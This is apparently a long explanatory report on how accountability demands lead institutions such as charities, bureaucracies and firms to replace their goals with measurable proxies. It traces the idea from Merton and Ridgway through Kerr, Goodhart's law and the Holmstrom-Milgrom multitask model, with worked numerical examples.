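# How accountability demands lead institutions to replace their goals with measurable proxies

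## What goal substitution is and how accountability brings it about

Goal substitution, which sociologists call goal displacement, happens when an institution starts to pursue a means or a measure in place of the goal it exists to serve. One common cause is accountability, a duty to answer to someone who can judge the answer and impose consequences. That person is often an outsider who cannot assess the work directly and so asks for evidence they can understand. Producing that evidence can then crowd out the work itself.

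For example, people who donate to a famine charity rarely meet anyone their money reached, so they cannot see how much good it did, but they can see the charity's accounts. Most American charities above a certain size file a yearly tax return, Form 990, which splits spending into programmes, administration and fundraising. Donors compare charities by their overhead ratio, which is administration plus fundraising divided by total spending. The ratio is a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for a goal nobody is measuring directly. It is also a legible measure, meaning that outsiders can read and check it without knowing anything about famine relief.

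Suppose Charity A spends $5 of every $100 on overhead and achieves one unit of good with each remaining dollar, for a total of 95 units. Charity B spends $25 of every $100 on overhead, some of it on training staff and tracking what works, and achieves two units with each remaining dollar, for a total of 150. A donor who chooses A for its lower overhead gets 55 fewer units of good per $100.

Suppose B copies A. It lets the trainers go, cuts overhead to $5 and has $95 left for programmes. Unless each of those dollars still achieves at least 1.58 units (150 ÷ 95), B does less good than before despite climbing the ranking. In general, if *o* is the overhead ratio and *e* is the good that each programme dollar does, a donated dollar does (1 − *o*) × *e* of good. The ranking uses only *o*, but *e* partly depends on *o*. Starting from B's original position, one more dollar of overhead reduces programme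 spending from $75 to $74, so it increases the total good done if it raises what each programme dollar achieves by more than about 1.4%. The overhead ratio rises by the same amount whether that dollar goes towards a competent bookkeeper, who might achieve this, or a second receptionist, who might not.

### Why outsiders ask for a number

Donors have good reason to check on charities. William Aramony of United Way of America committed fraud worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the New Era Ponzi scheme raised $500 million from donors before it collapsed. *Anatomy of the Nonprofit Starvation Cycle* (Lecy and Searing, 2014) connects scandals like these with the demand for watchdogs such as GuideStar, which has published charities' tax data since 1996, and Charity Navigator, which has given charities star ratings since 2002. The paper also describes a case where the ratio reflected a real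 problem that donors could recognise without medical expertise. The Cancer Fund of America spent more than two thirds of its budget on fundraising, and 13 times as much on salaries for the founder's family as on programmes.

The same worry applies to almost any expert work. In *Transparency is Surveillance*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen observes that experts working out of sight can use all their training and intuition, but can also be "selfish, nepotistic, biased, and careless". An outsider often cannot tell sincere expert judgement from favouritism expressed in the same terms. Nguyen argues that exposure to public assessment weakens expert judgement, but he rightly treats the public's suspicion as reasonable.

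This report distinguishes transparency from accountability. Transparency means making information about one's activities available to others, with or without sanctions, as when a charity posts its tax return online. Accountability also involves consequences, as when a government agency caps the overhead it will pay for and can refuse to renew the contract. According to Alliance magazine, Charity Navigator has defined accountability as a charity's duty or readiness to explain what it does to the people with a stake in it. That definition omits consequences, but Charity Navigator's ratings still have them. It cannot fine charities, but donors read the ratings and take their money elsewhere.

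### The chain from a demand for justification to a changed aim

The process runs through seven steps. Stopping any one of them would stop the ones after it, or at least weaken them.

1. The goal is hard to assess. As the consultants Gregory and Howard (2009) point out in *The Nonprofit Starvation Cycle*, charities differ so much that they share no common indicator of whether their programmes work.
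2. The overseer lacks expertise, or time, or both. Nguyen gives the example of a scientist who becomes a chief executive: she could in principle judge her company's research departments, but she doesn't have the hours. A member of the public with $50 to give usually lacks the background as well.
3. The overseer demands a justification all the same, because it is their money, or the public's.
4. The institution and the overseer settle on a legible measure. For charities the overhead ratio was convenient, since the figures were already on the tax form.
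5. Someone attaches consequences to the measure, such as grants, donations or a star rating.
6. The institution changes its conduct to improve the measure.
7. The institution changes its aims. People inside it begin to treat the measure as what they are there to achieve, and would go on doing so if the overseer left.

People can change what they do without changing their aims. A charity director may cut a post she knows she needs, resent having to, and restore it as soon as the funder relents. Full goal substitution requires the seventh step, in which the aims themselves change, and that step is by far the hardest to observe from outside.

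### What the overhead ratio did to charities

Funders attached consequences. Gregory and Howard, of the charity consultancy Bridgespan Group, studied four national charities serving young people. The charities' government contracts all capped indirect costs at 15% of the grant or less, and foundations allowed 10 to 15% on average. Another Bridgespan client added up the hours its staff spent meeting one government grant's reporting requirements and found that administration cost about 31% of the grant's value, while the funder allowed 13% for indirect costs.

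Private donors pushed the same way. In a 2001 survey by the BBB Wise Giving Alliance, a charity evaluator, more than half of American adults said that overhead should be 20% or less. They also ranked the overhead ratio and financial transparency above the success of a charity's programmes as reasons to give. *Avoiding overhead aversion in charity* (Gneezy, Keenan and Gneezy, 2014) reports a laboratory experiment in which donations fell as overhead rose, but only when the donors themselves had to pay for it. Donors may read high overhead as a sign of waste, but if that were their only objection, it shouldn't matter whose money covers it. Uri Gneezy later wrote in *The Psychology of Overhead Aversion*, for Behavioral Scientist, that he knows he should care about impact but in practice cares about both impact and overhead.

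Gregory and Howard describe a cycle in which funders hold unrealistic expectations about what it costs to run a charity, and charities feel pressure to conform. Charities then spend too little on overhead and report even less than they spend, and the low figures reinforce the funders' expectations. A charity that reports its true costs alone risks losing a major funder while its rivals carry on as before, so each charity has a reason to keep underreporting even if all of them would be better off if they all reported accurately.

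The damage is mostly mundane. At one youth network in the Bridgespan research, program staff spent a quarter of their time collecting data by hand, and one employee spent half of hers typing results into an old database. *Getting What We Pay For* (Wing and Hager, 2004) drew on case studies of nine charities and found that smaller ones tended to invest less in their own infrastructure, which compromised their effectiveness. Grants that limited overhead were part of the reason. Both samples are small (Bridgespan's had four charities), and Bridgespan's clients would benefit if funders paid more overhead, so these studies are better evidence of how pressure on overhead harms charities than of how common that harm is.

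Lecy and Searing analysed nonprofits' tax returns from 1985 to 2007 and found that average reported overhead fell from 20.9% to 18.3% of spending. Administration fell further, from 19.1% to 15.3%, while fundraising rose from 1.8% to 3%. Staff wages and professional fees shrank as a share of spending, and executive pay grew. The shift from administration to fundraising fits the cycle fairly well.

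The fall in overhead is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Lecy and Searing say they cannot separate real cuts from changes in bookkeeping, and cheaper office technology over the same two decades could also explain some of the fall. The timing also fits poorly with the idea that rating websites caused it. Lecy and Searing's year-by-year estimates, which adjust for a charity's size and field, show that overhead had already dropped by 1.4 of the eventual 2.5 percentage points by 1996, the year GuideStar started. It rose slightly after 2003, when Charity Navigator was new. Pressure from government agencies and foundations is at least as plausible a cause. In a survey that Gregory and Howard cite, 36% of charities felt pressure from government agencies to keep overhead down, 30% from donors and 24% from foundations.

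A later journal article, *The Nonprofit Starvation Cycle: Does Overhead Spending Really Impact Program Outcomes?*, tested whether low overhead makes charities worse at their work, using American arts and cultural charities between 2008 and 2018. Outcomes improved as overhead rose, up to an optimum, and got worse beyond it. We would expect this pattern from the arithmetic of charities A and B if the first dollars of overhead buy essentials and later ones buy less. The study covers only one kind of charity, and its observational data don't prove that overhead caused the outcomes. Still, the result is evidence against both the idea that less overhead is always better and the idea that overhead never matters.

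### Gaming, surrogation and honest simplification

A charity with a flattering overhead ratio may be doing any of several things, and they call for different remedies.

Gaming means improving the measured result in ways that do not serve the goal, or that harm it. Someone who games a measure still knows what the goal is. A finance chief told Gregory and Howard about a peer organisation that booked 70% of its finance director's time as programme work, and called it "preposterous". The four charities in their study reported overhead of 13 to 22% when the true range was 17 to 35%. The figures are easy to manipulate because they were never very reliable. At most of the sites that the Urban Institute (2004) examined, the split between programmes and overhead was based on one or two staff members' yearly estimate, from memory, of how everyone had spent their time.

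Institutions can report wrong figures without intending to mislead. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Study Examines Causes Behind Reporting Errors on Federal Tax Returns*, charities sometimes understate fundraising costs to hide them, but just as often because they lack the resources to track costs properly. Underfunding the accounts department makes a charity's figures less accurate, including its overhead ratio.

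Surrogation happens when people lose sight of the difference between a measure and the goal, and act as if the measure were the goal. One of the chief executives in Gregory and Howard's study had known for years that his charity needed a chief operating officer to grow. When the board created the post, the staff resisted. "They had lived so long in a starved organization," he said, that the idea shocked them. No funder was present, so this looks like the seventh step of the chain. But this is one executive's account of his colleagues, who may have had other objections. Surrogation can also affect overseers. The donors who ranked overhead above programme success in the 2001 survey may have confused the two, or they may have trusted the accounts more than charities' stories of success. The ranking doesn't show which. Uri Gneezy dislikes overhead but knows that impact is what counts, so his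 dislike is not surrogation.

Some proxies are honest simplifications, which everyone knows are crude but which are still useful. Nguyen's *The Limits of Data* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2024) gives the example of the legal limit of 0.08% blood alcohol for drivers, which stands in for impairment. Some people are impaired below the limit and others are fine above it, but anyone with a breathalyser gets about the same reading. The voting age of 18 stands in for maturity in a similar way. These proxies last partly because it is hard to improve a result without serving the goal. The easiest way to pass a breath test is to drink less, and nobody can bring forward their eighteenth birthday. By contrast, the easiest way to lower an overhead ratio is to reclassify some salaries or leave a post empty. That difference largely explains whether a proxy stays reliable under pressure, which is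 the subject of what economists later named Goodhart's law.

### How the raters changed the measure

The overhead ratio can be an honest simplification if people use it for a narrower purpose. In the open letter *To the Donors of America*, the heads of the BBB Wise Giving Alliance, GuideStar and Charity Navigator called overhead a poor measure of a charity's performance and said that many charities should spend more on overhead (Taylor, Harold and Berger, 2013). They added that, at the extremes, the ratio can help to root out fraud and poor financial management.

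Charity Navigator changed its ratings gradually. *27% of Groups Scored by Charity Navigator Will See Ratings Change* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2016) reported that, until 2016, a charity could not get a perfect score if it reported any administrative or fundraising costs. After that, a charity could earn full marks on that measure with 85% of its spending on programmes. Charity Navigator (2022) merged its finance-centred star rating into a four-part system that also covers results, leadership and culture. In September 2023 it dropped the administrative and fundraising percentages as separate items. It has also lowered the threshold for programme spending from 85% to 70%, explaining that new evidence showed higher programme spending does not always lead to greater impact.

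In the invented example, charity A spends 95% of its money on programmes and charity B spends 75%. B would have missed the old threshold, which would have given it a reason to sack its trainers. Both charities meet the new threshold, and neither gains by cutting non-programme spending further. The ratio still counts towards the score, but it now works as a check for outliers, which is close to the use that the 2013 letter defended.

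Donors' expectations have changed less. Some charities advertise that 100% of donations go to programmes, usually because a few wealthy backers pay the overhead. Gneezy and colleagues proposed this arrangement as a way round donors' dislike of paying for administration. Lecy and Searing call it misleading, because these charities spend about as much on overhead as others do, and the claim teaches donors to expect a figure no charity can reach. The BBB Wise Giving Alliance's *Wise Giving Guide* (2026) tells donors to treat a 100% claim as a red flag and warns that pressure for unrealistically high programme spending can do harm. The arrangement may well raise money for the charity that uses it, but it harms every other charity.

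Charity Navigator is now trying to measure something closer to the goal. Its *Spring 2026 Rating Methodology Update* (2026) introduces a tool in which charities report their own outcomes, label each figure as a guess, an estimate or a direct measurement, and enter a programme budget. The tool then uses the budget to calculate a cost per outcome. Estimates and direct measurements earn more credit than guesses. Ranking by cost per outcome would have put charity B ahead of charity A, which ranking by overhead ratio could not do. But the charities choose the outcomes and supply the figures, so a charity that wants a better score has a reason to favour outcomes that are cheap to produce and easy to count. The tool began as a pilot for the first 500 participants, and Charity Navigator's *The 2026 New Enhanced Encompass Rating System* (2026) puts its full integration in 2027, so it is too early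 to know how charities will respond.

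## 1940 to 1968: sociologists find rules and counts becoming ends

Sociologists first looked for the causes of goal substitution mostly inside organisations. In 1911 Robert Michels argued that political parties come to put their own survival ahead of their founding purpose. In 1940 the American sociologist Robert Merton described a different substitution, in which officials come to value a rule more than its purpose.

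### How a rule becomes an end

Merton (1957) republished the essay in revised form in *Social Theory and Social Structure*. He starts from the German sociologist Max Weber, who stressed bureaucracy's precision, reliability and efficiency. Merton accepts this view and asks what the same structure does badly.

A large organisation needs its officials to be predictable. Two clerks in different towns should decide the same claim in the same way, and colleagues who dislike each other must still be able to rely on each other's work. Orders alone won't achieve this. Officials have to care about being methodical and staying within their authority, so the organisation cultivates those feelings, and does so more strongly than the work requires, as an engineer designs a bridge to carry more than its expected load.

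Because of that safety margin, officials transfer their feelings from the organisation's aims to the details of its rules until, in Merton's phrase, "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value". They come to value for itself a rule they first valued because it was useful. Officials then apply the rule even to cases its writers never imagined, and even if doing so defeats its purpose. Their devotion, which in general makes the office efficient, makes it inefficient in these cases, and they seldom notice.

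Bureaucratic careers strengthen officials' attachment to rules. Pensions, regular pay rises and promotion by seniority reward conformity, and Merton thinks they make officials timid as well as reliable. Seniority also leaves colleagues little to compete over, so they tend to unite in defending their shared interests. He cites officials who withheld information from a new elected chief because they felt slighted by him, and others who sent a domineering chief more documents than he could read or sign.

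Merton thinks pride in their craft may explain the officials' behavior better than self-interest does. He notes that even pickpockets will take on a difficult pocket for the prestige. The distinction matters for reforming an office, because new criteria for promotion would change what is in the officials' interest but not their pride in the work.

Merton's main example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen declared in 1927 that he intended to become an American citizen. Citizenship required five years' continuous residence, and the naturalisation bureau ruled that he had broken his by going to Antarctica. He had gone on a ship flying the American flag, as a member of an American expedition, to a region Americans had explored and claimed. The bureau said it could not treat the expedition's base as American soil without getting into international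 questions where it had no authority.

Continuous residence is an easily checked measure of something like commitment to the country, and it plainly failed in Balchen's case. It is less clear that the officials had forgotten the rule's purpose. An official who understood it might still decline to settle a territorial claim for the sake of one applicant. Merton's theory is about what officials feel, which we can't tell from their decision alone.

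Absurd decisions also don't prove that officials should follow rules less strictly. Suppose strict clerks decide 96 of every 100 applications correctly and get the four unusual ones wrong. Clerks with more discretion get those four right but, through favouritism or carelessness, get six of the ordinary ones wrong. The strict office makes fewer mistakes, even though its mistakes are the ones newspapers report. Merton also sees value in impersonal rules. He argues that when officials accuse a colleague of favouritism or nepotism, their resentment helps protect the organisation.

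He also notices that the public has little power over these offices. Balchen could not apply to a rival naturalisation bureau the way an unhappy customer can go to another firm. Bureaucracies let outsiders discuss their policies but keep their techniques almost entirely out of public discussion. Outsiders who want to check the work therefore have little information beyond what the office chooses to report, and a count of cases is among the easiest things to report.

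### Counting interviews

Peter Blau, who wrote his doctoral thesis under Merton, examined how staff dealt with one another in two government agencies in *The dynamics of bureaucracy* (Blau, 1963), first published in 1955. One was a state employment agency, where interviewers tried to place job seekers in work.

Public employment interviewers are also the first case in V. F. Ridgway's *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements* (1956), an early review of what happens when managers judge work by numbers. According to a summary by Martin, an emeritus professor of accounting, the agency evaluated interviewers by how many interviews they held. They interviewed applicants quickly and placed very few of them.

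To see how this happens, suppose an interviewer has 420 minutes a day, and a longer interview gives her a better chance of matching the applicant to a job.

| Length of interview | Interviews a day | Chance of placing each applicant | Placements a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 28 | 5% | 1.4 |
| 30 minutes | 14 | 20% | 2.8 |
| 60 minutes | 7 | 30% | 2.1 |

If each interview lasts *t* minutes and places the applicant with probability *p*(*t*), she makes (420 ÷ *t*) × *p*(*t*) placements a day. Her supervisor sees only 420 ÷ *t*, which always rises as interviews get shorter. By going from 30 minutes to 15, she doubles her count and halves her placements. The count can still be useful, because if she had been spending an hour on each applicant, pressure to see more people would at first have raised her placements. The harm begins at about half an hour, when shortening interviews further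 still raises her count but lowers her placements.

This doesn't require the feeling Merton describes. An interviewer who games the count has the same reason to hurry as a colleague who has fallen into surrogation. A supervisor could tell them apart only by dropping the count and seeing who slowed down.

### One measure, several, or a weighted score

Ridgway sorted measurement schemes by whether they used a single measure, several separate measures, or several combined into a composite score, and he found problems with all three types.

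Single measures also caused problems in his other cases. Investigators at a law enforcement agency had a quota of eight cases a month. Toward the end of the month, they picked quick, easy cases and delayed or ignored harder ones, including some that were more urgent. Factory managers with a production quota likewise worked on customers' easy orders and ignored the sequence in which orders had arrived. Managers under pressure to set monthly production records neglected repairs and maintenance. Where a firm compared its actual costs with the costs it expected, called standard costs, managers spent a good deal of energy debating how to allocate indirect costs and explaining away the differences.

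The remedies would differ too. Judging the factory manager on several years' output would encourage him to maintain his equipment, because breakdowns would reduce his later output. A longer period would do little for the law enforcement agency, because its investigators could keep choosing easy cases. Their supervisor would have to assign the cases or give more credit for hard ones. Either remedy would require her to recognize hard cases, and a simple quota attracts overseers because it doesn't require that knowledge.

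The obvious response to the faults of a single measure is to use several, as the management writer Peter Drucker had recommended in *The Practice of Management* (1954). The book listed eight areas to watch, including profitability, innovation, workers' attitudes and public responsibility. Ridgway objected that each manager then has to judge whether an improvement in one area is worth a loss in another. Knowing that repairs and finishing an order both matter doesn't help a manager decide which to spend an afternoon on.

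This objection is weaker than it looks. She would face that choice even if nobody measured anything, and with separate figures her superior can at least see that output has risen while maintenance has slipped. The more serious problem is that an overseer who asked for numbers to avoid judging the work still has to judge it when eight numbers move in different directions.

A composite measure settles the trade-off in advance by giving each component a weight. Martin explains that this reduces the temptation to relieve pressure in one area by neglecting another. But the weights then influence which work gets done. Suppose a factory's score is 70% output and 30% maintenance, and one more hour would raise the output figure by two points or the maintenance figure by four. Output adds 1.4 to the score and maintenance adds 1.2, so the manager works on output. With weights of 60% and 40%, output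 adds 1.2 and maintenance 1.6, so she does the repairs. Whoever sets the weights needs to know what a repair is worth to the factory, and work left out of the formula doesn't raise the score at all.

Ridgway's evidence on composite measures is thin. He discussed two, and mentioned no problems with the one the American Institute of Management used to rate the managements of corporations from outside. The other, used by the Air Force, reportedly brought tension, conflicts over roles and values, low morale, hostility between crews and distorted communication. Most of these problems aren't goal substitution, since a crew with low morale can still fly its missions well. The distorted communication is the most worrying, because a commander who can't trust what crews tell him has lost one of his ways of checking the score.

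Ridgway called quantitative measures useful tools but objected to using them indiscriminately and placing too much confidence in them. He concluded that nobody yet understood their effects on motivation well enough. His examples show that each kind of scheme can go wrong, but not how often, because he was looking for cases where it had.

His most quoted point, according to Psych Safety's *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements*, a digest of the article, is that staff are likely to read even a measure meant only to inform as a definition of what matters in their job. If he was right, a measure can change conduct before anyone attaches a reward or penalty to it, and publishing a figure could be enough to make staff start putting it ahead of the goal. An agency that posted interview totals only to plan its rota might find interviews getting shorter. But staff may instead be responding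 to a consequence they expect, because they may reasonably suspect that a manager who collects a figure will one day use it against them.

### Are intangible goals more exposed?

Warner and Havens (1968), in *Goal displacement and the intangibility of organizational goals*, argued that organizations are prone to replace intangible goals with other ones. A plausible reason is that failure to meet an intangible goal is hard to notice. A bakery's customers will soon complain if its bread gets worse, but a society for the promotion of civic virtue can drift for years without its staff finding out. The staff can see membership, meetings held and money raised, so they cite those figures when someone asks what the society has achieved.

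Yet the goals in Ridgway's cases were mostly tangible. An employment agency can count the people it places, and a factory manager can check whether the machines have been repaired. So rules or counts can replace an institution's goal even when that goal is tangible. An intangible goal also isn't enough to cause the problem. Friends who sing together for pleasure have a goal that nobody could measure, but they have no funder to satisfy and no rulebook to grow attached to.

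The weaker claim, that intangible goals are more exposed than tangible ones, remains. A known case is a poor guide to whether it is true, because somebody had to notice the case. Someone could count the placements, so we know that the hurried interviews failed. If the agency's goal had been to restore its clients' self-respect, the same hurry might have done as much damage without leaving any figures to prove it.

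Suppose substitution occurs in 20 of every 100 organisations with tangible goals and 40 of every 100 with intangible ones. If observers catch 90% of the tangible cases and 30% of the intangible ones, they will report 18 and 12 cases respectively, and wrongly conclude that substitution is more common where goals are tangible. Observers can also overcount substitution where goals are intangible. If a civic society holds many meetings, a critic may accuse it of having made meetings its goal, and the society will find it hard to prove that the meetings do any good.

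To test whether the difficulty of observing a goal causes drift or only hides it, a researcher would need to know more about the goal than the overseer does. She could follow applicants for a year after their interviews to see who was still in work, and show the results to supervisors in only some offices. In the other offices, her follow-up would be an audit measure, a second measure of the same goal with no reward attached. She could then detect substitution equally well in every office. If offices drifted further when their supervisors couldn't see the results, the difficulty of observing the goal would be contributing to the drift.

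Intangibility probably contributes, because an institution that doesn't learn of its failures has less reason to correct them, though this argument rests only on plausibility. It also suggests that the important factor is how much the overseer can see, which can change even when the goal doesn't. For example, a famine charity's work is tangible to the people it feeds, but a donor thousands of miles away still looks at its overhead ratio.

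Such a test needs a comparison group, which this early work mostly lacked. Merton reasoned from an idealised bureaucracy, illustrated with cases. Ridgway's employment interviewers placed few people while their agency counted interviews, but placements also depend on how many employers are hiring, and only comparison with a similar office that did not count interviews could show how much effect the count had. Blau came closer in *Co-operation and competition in a bureaucracy* (1954), which compared a section of the employment agency whose interviewers competed with one whose interviewers co-operated. But nobody had assigned interviewers to the two sections at random, so their supervisors, their applicants or the interviewers themselves could explain any difference in results.

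Merton and Ridgway also said little about why outsiders wanted counts. Merton attributed the pressure to conform to the organisation's own need for reliability, and Ridgway's cases mostly concern managers measuring their own staff. Economists later modelled how a worker divides her effort when her employer can measure only some of it. Historians and sociologists did not trace official numbers to outsiders' distrust until the 1990s.

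## 1975 to 1991: from warnings to a model of effort and measurement

Merton attributed goal substitution to the feelings officials develop. In a 1975 article, the management scholar Steven Kerr offered a simpler explanation, that people find out what earns a reward and then do it, or pretend to. In the updated version, *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), he argues that managers often hope for one kind of behaviour while rewarding another, and then complain that their staff lack motivation.

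Universities are one of his examples. Society hopes that professors will teach well, but universities reward them almost entirely for research. Few good teachers win a teaching prize, the prizes bring little money, and universities rarely punish bad teaching. Publications also help a professor get a job elsewhere, because other universities can count them, while good teaching is harder to document. A professor with one free afternoon therefore has good reason to finish a paper rather than improve a lecture, even if she thinks teaching matters more.

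A large American insurance company wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately, and it judged accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Policyholders were likely to complain if they were underpaid but often kept quiet if they were overpaid. Doctors' statements often left it unclear which of two operations a patient had had, and writing to ask would have hurt a clerk's record on another standard, the share of claims paid within two days. New clerks soon learned the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!"

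The company's pay rises made things worse. At most two outstanding workers in each section got 5%, nearly everyone else got 4%, and people whose negligence might have got them sacked elsewhere still got 3%. But anyone who was absent or late three times in six months lost the whole rise. On a salary of $10,000, excellent work earned $100 more than ordinary work, while a third absence cost either worker at least $400. The company recorded good attendance, but it counted a ten-day absence as one absence, so someone close to a third could stay off sick until the first was more than six months old.

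Kerr blames these failures partly on managers' fascination with "objective" standards and partly on some work being easier to see than other work. He allows that simple numerical standards may succeed where the work is highly predictable. He also suggests that some managers are hypocrites who are getting exactly what they want. Such cases are not goal substitution, because the leaders never held the goal they professed.

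Like Ridgway, Kerr collected examples of failure, so his cases don't show how often rewards fail. He also doesn't claim that rewards explain all behaviour. He calls the manager "a fortunate bystander" when employees do good work that nobody rewards.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Also in 1975, Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, formulated what is now called Goodhart's law. Central banks could not control inflation directly, so they hoped to control it through the money supply, which had seemed to move predictably with national income and so with prices. Definitions of the money supply differ in which bank deposits they include, and each central bank tended to choose the one with the most stable record.

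By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the worst breakdowns seemed to affect the definitions that central banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney, Goodhart said that any pattern in past statistics "will tend to collapse" once the authorities try to use it to control something. He meant it as a joke. In an essay reposted online as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls it a throwaway line based on limited observation and contrasts it with the Lucas critique, a more rigorous argument by the economist Robert Lucas. Lucas argued that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so relationships estimated under the old policy may not survive.

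Britain's experience shows how such a relationship can fail. In 1971 the Bank of England replaced its limits on lending with a more competitive system, and banks began to offer much higher interest rates on large deposits. Some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a bank loan and depositing the money. This added to broad money, which includes such deposits, without anyone spending more. Narrow money, which the Bank paid less attention to, kept its old relationship with spending and interest rates. But the Bank had not yet published a target for broad money, so the new competition between banks explains this case better than pressure from a target.

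Luck may also explain part of the pattern Goodhart noticed. Suppose a central bank compares five definitions of money and picks the one that has tracked national income most closely. Some of that close fit is probably chance, so it will probably weaken more than the others' fit even if nobody reacts to the choice. But luck alone shouldn't make the chosen definition fit worse than the others. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, published by the Reserve Bank of Australia in 1986, cites a study of developed economies by Andersen (1985), which found that the targeted definition in each country had a different relationship with the economy from the untargeted ones. This suggests that people respond to targeting, but it isn't conclusive, because central banks had not chosen their targets at random.

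Goodhart later described a second way a target can fail, because of the authorities who set it. Once they have announced a target, they want to show that they have met it, so they may change their own behaviour or ignore signs that the people they regulate are manipulating the result. An overseer who has promised the public an improvement may therefore be a poor judge of whether it is real.

The American social scientist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion about social indicators, the figures governments use to track things like crime and schooling. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, thinks Campbell probably reached it before Goodhart. According to Campbell's law, the more people rely on an indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to monitor.

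Those are different kinds of damage. Suppose a city promotes police commanders whose districts record fewer thefts. A commander could tell his officers to log stolen wallets as lost property, which would corrupt the figure. Or he could move detectives from fraud to theft, which might actually reduce thefts but let fraudsters go free. An auditor checking the theft reports could discover the false entries in the first case, but would find nothing wrong with the figures in the second.

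Most people now know these ideas through a sentence that the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote in a 1997 article about audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart said only that statistical relationships tend to collapse. Strathern's version covers any measure and leaves out "tend to", which makes it more memorable but less accurate. The legal alcohol limit for drivers, for example, has been a target for decades and is still a useful measure. We can't use any of the three sayings to predict whether rewarding a particular measure will help or harm.

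### Why employers pay fixed wages

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, gave conditions for when rewarding measured results helps and when it harms. They began with the puzzle that firms use less performance pay than standard economic theory predicts. In that theory, paying people by results makes them work harder but exposes them to risk, because results depend partly on luck. Yet many firms pay a fixed wage even when they have good measures of output and employees who would respond to a bonus.

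Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that most jobs involve more than one task, so a reward also changes how workers divide their attention. Tests can measure pupils' basic skills more easily than their curiosity or creative thinking. If a teacher's pay depends on test scores, she has a reason to spend more time on the tests and less on encouraging curiosity and creativity. How strongly a school should reward basic skills therefore depends on how well it can measure the rest of a teacher's work.

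They apply the same reasoning to home improvements. A homeowner can easily check whether a builder finished on time, and delays are common and disruptive, yet contracts rarely include a bonus for punctuality. Suppose the owner can't measure care and attention to detail, and the job is worthless without them. A builder on a fixed fee is willing to work a certain number of hours and doesn't mind how he divides them, so he follows the owner's wishes. Even a tiny bonus for punctuality gives him a reason to spend every hour on speed and neglect the care the job needs. A fixed fee is therefore better, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. Bonuses for finishing on time are common in commercial construction, where the work is more standardised and buyers can check its quality.

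### A worked example

The builder switches completely because an hour spent on speed is a perfect substitute for an hour spent on care. In most jobs the shift is more gradual. Here is a simplified example with invented numbers.

A teacher puts effort *e*₁ into skills that a test measures and *e*₂ into everything else. She gets satisfaction *m* from each unit of either kind of effort, and a reward *b* for each unit of measured effort. Her total gain is

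(*m* + *b*)*e*₁ + *m*·*e*₂

and the cost to her is

½(*e*₁² + *e*₂²) + *g*·*e*₁·*e*₂.

Because of the squares, each extra unit of effort costs her more than the last. The number *g*, which here lies between 0 and 1, is how far the two tasks compete. The higher it is, the more tiring each task becomes when she does more of the other. She adds effort to each task until a little more would cost her as much as she would gain from it:

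*m* + *b* = *e*₁ + *g*·*e*₂

*m* = *e*₂ + *g*·*e*₁

Solving these two equations gives

*e*₁ = (*m* + *b* − *g*·*m*) ÷ (1 − *g*²)

*e*₂ = (*m* − *g*(*m* + *b*)) ÷ (1 − *g*²)

Let *m* be 1 and *g* be 0.5. Suppose the school values her work at *e*₁ + *k*·*e*₂, where *k* is how much a unit of unmeasured effort is worth compared with a unit of measured effort.

| Reward *b* | Measured effort *e*₁ | Unmeasured effort *e*₂ | Value if *k* = 3 | Value if *k* = 1 |
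|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.67 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

An outsider who looks only at the measure sees it triple. If unmeasured work is worth three times as much as measured work, the total value of the school's work has fallen by a quarter. If both kinds are worth the same, it has risen by half. The outsider can't tell which has happened, because the measured figures are the same in both cases.

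Raising the reward by one unit raises measured effort by 1 ÷ (1 − *g*²) and lowers unmeasured effort by *g* ÷ (1 − *g*²). The value to the school changes by (1 − *k*·*g*) ÷ (1 − *g*²), so the reward does harm whenever *k* × *g* is more than 1. In the table, *k* × *g* is 1.5 when *k* is 3 and 0.5 when *k* is 1. Holmstrom and Milgrom's more general formula for the best reward has the same threshold. Past it, the formula gives a negative reward, which is a penalty for measured work. But if workers can freely lower their measured results, a penalty would only encourage them to do so, and the best reward is zero.

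The rule holds only while the teacher still has unmeasured effort to withdraw. Once the reward exceeds 1, *e*₂ stays at zero and further increases only add measured work, so the value to the school rises again. It returns to 2.67 when the reward reaches about 1.67. The school then pays about 4.4 in rewards (1.67 × 2.67) for the same value it had with no reward.

When much of the goal can't be measured, weak rewards can beat strong ones. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an institution that wants to keep strong rewards can give the tasks that are easiest to measure to one employee and the rest to another, and reward only the first one strongly. This isn't always possible, since two factory workers can't make the same part with one responsible only for speed and the other only for quality. The employer can also ban competing activities, such as personal phone calls at work. Holmstrom and Milgrom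 think bureaucracy's rigid rules may be a sensible response of this kind where managers can't measure performance well, which makes the rules that troubled Merton look more reasonable.

Some evidence from business fits the theory. Fast-food chains such as McDonald's let franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales revenue, but typically gave managers of company-owned restaurants no explicit bonus on sales or profit. A franchisee loses money if her restaurant's reputation falls, so a strong incentive to sell is less likely to make her neglect that reputation. Because a salaried manager doesn't own the restaurant, a sales bonus might tempt him to neglect things that pay off only later. Electronics firms were more likely to employ their own salespeople than to use independent agents where individual sales were hard to measure. Other theories might also explain these patterns, and none of this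 evidence tests what happens when outsiders demand a number.

### What the model leaves out

In the example, the reward doesn't change what the teacher cares about. If the school abolishes it, she immediately goes back to 0.67 units of each kind of effort. The model therefore covers the sixth step of the chain, in which people change what they do, but not the seventh, in which they change what they are trying to achieve. Suppose instead that the reward had taught her to care only about test scores. After the school dropped it, she would put one unit of effort into the test and none into the rest of her work. With *k* at 3, the value to the school would be 1.00 instead of 2.67. Psychologists and accounting researchers later ran experiments on whether people come to confuse a measure with its goal.

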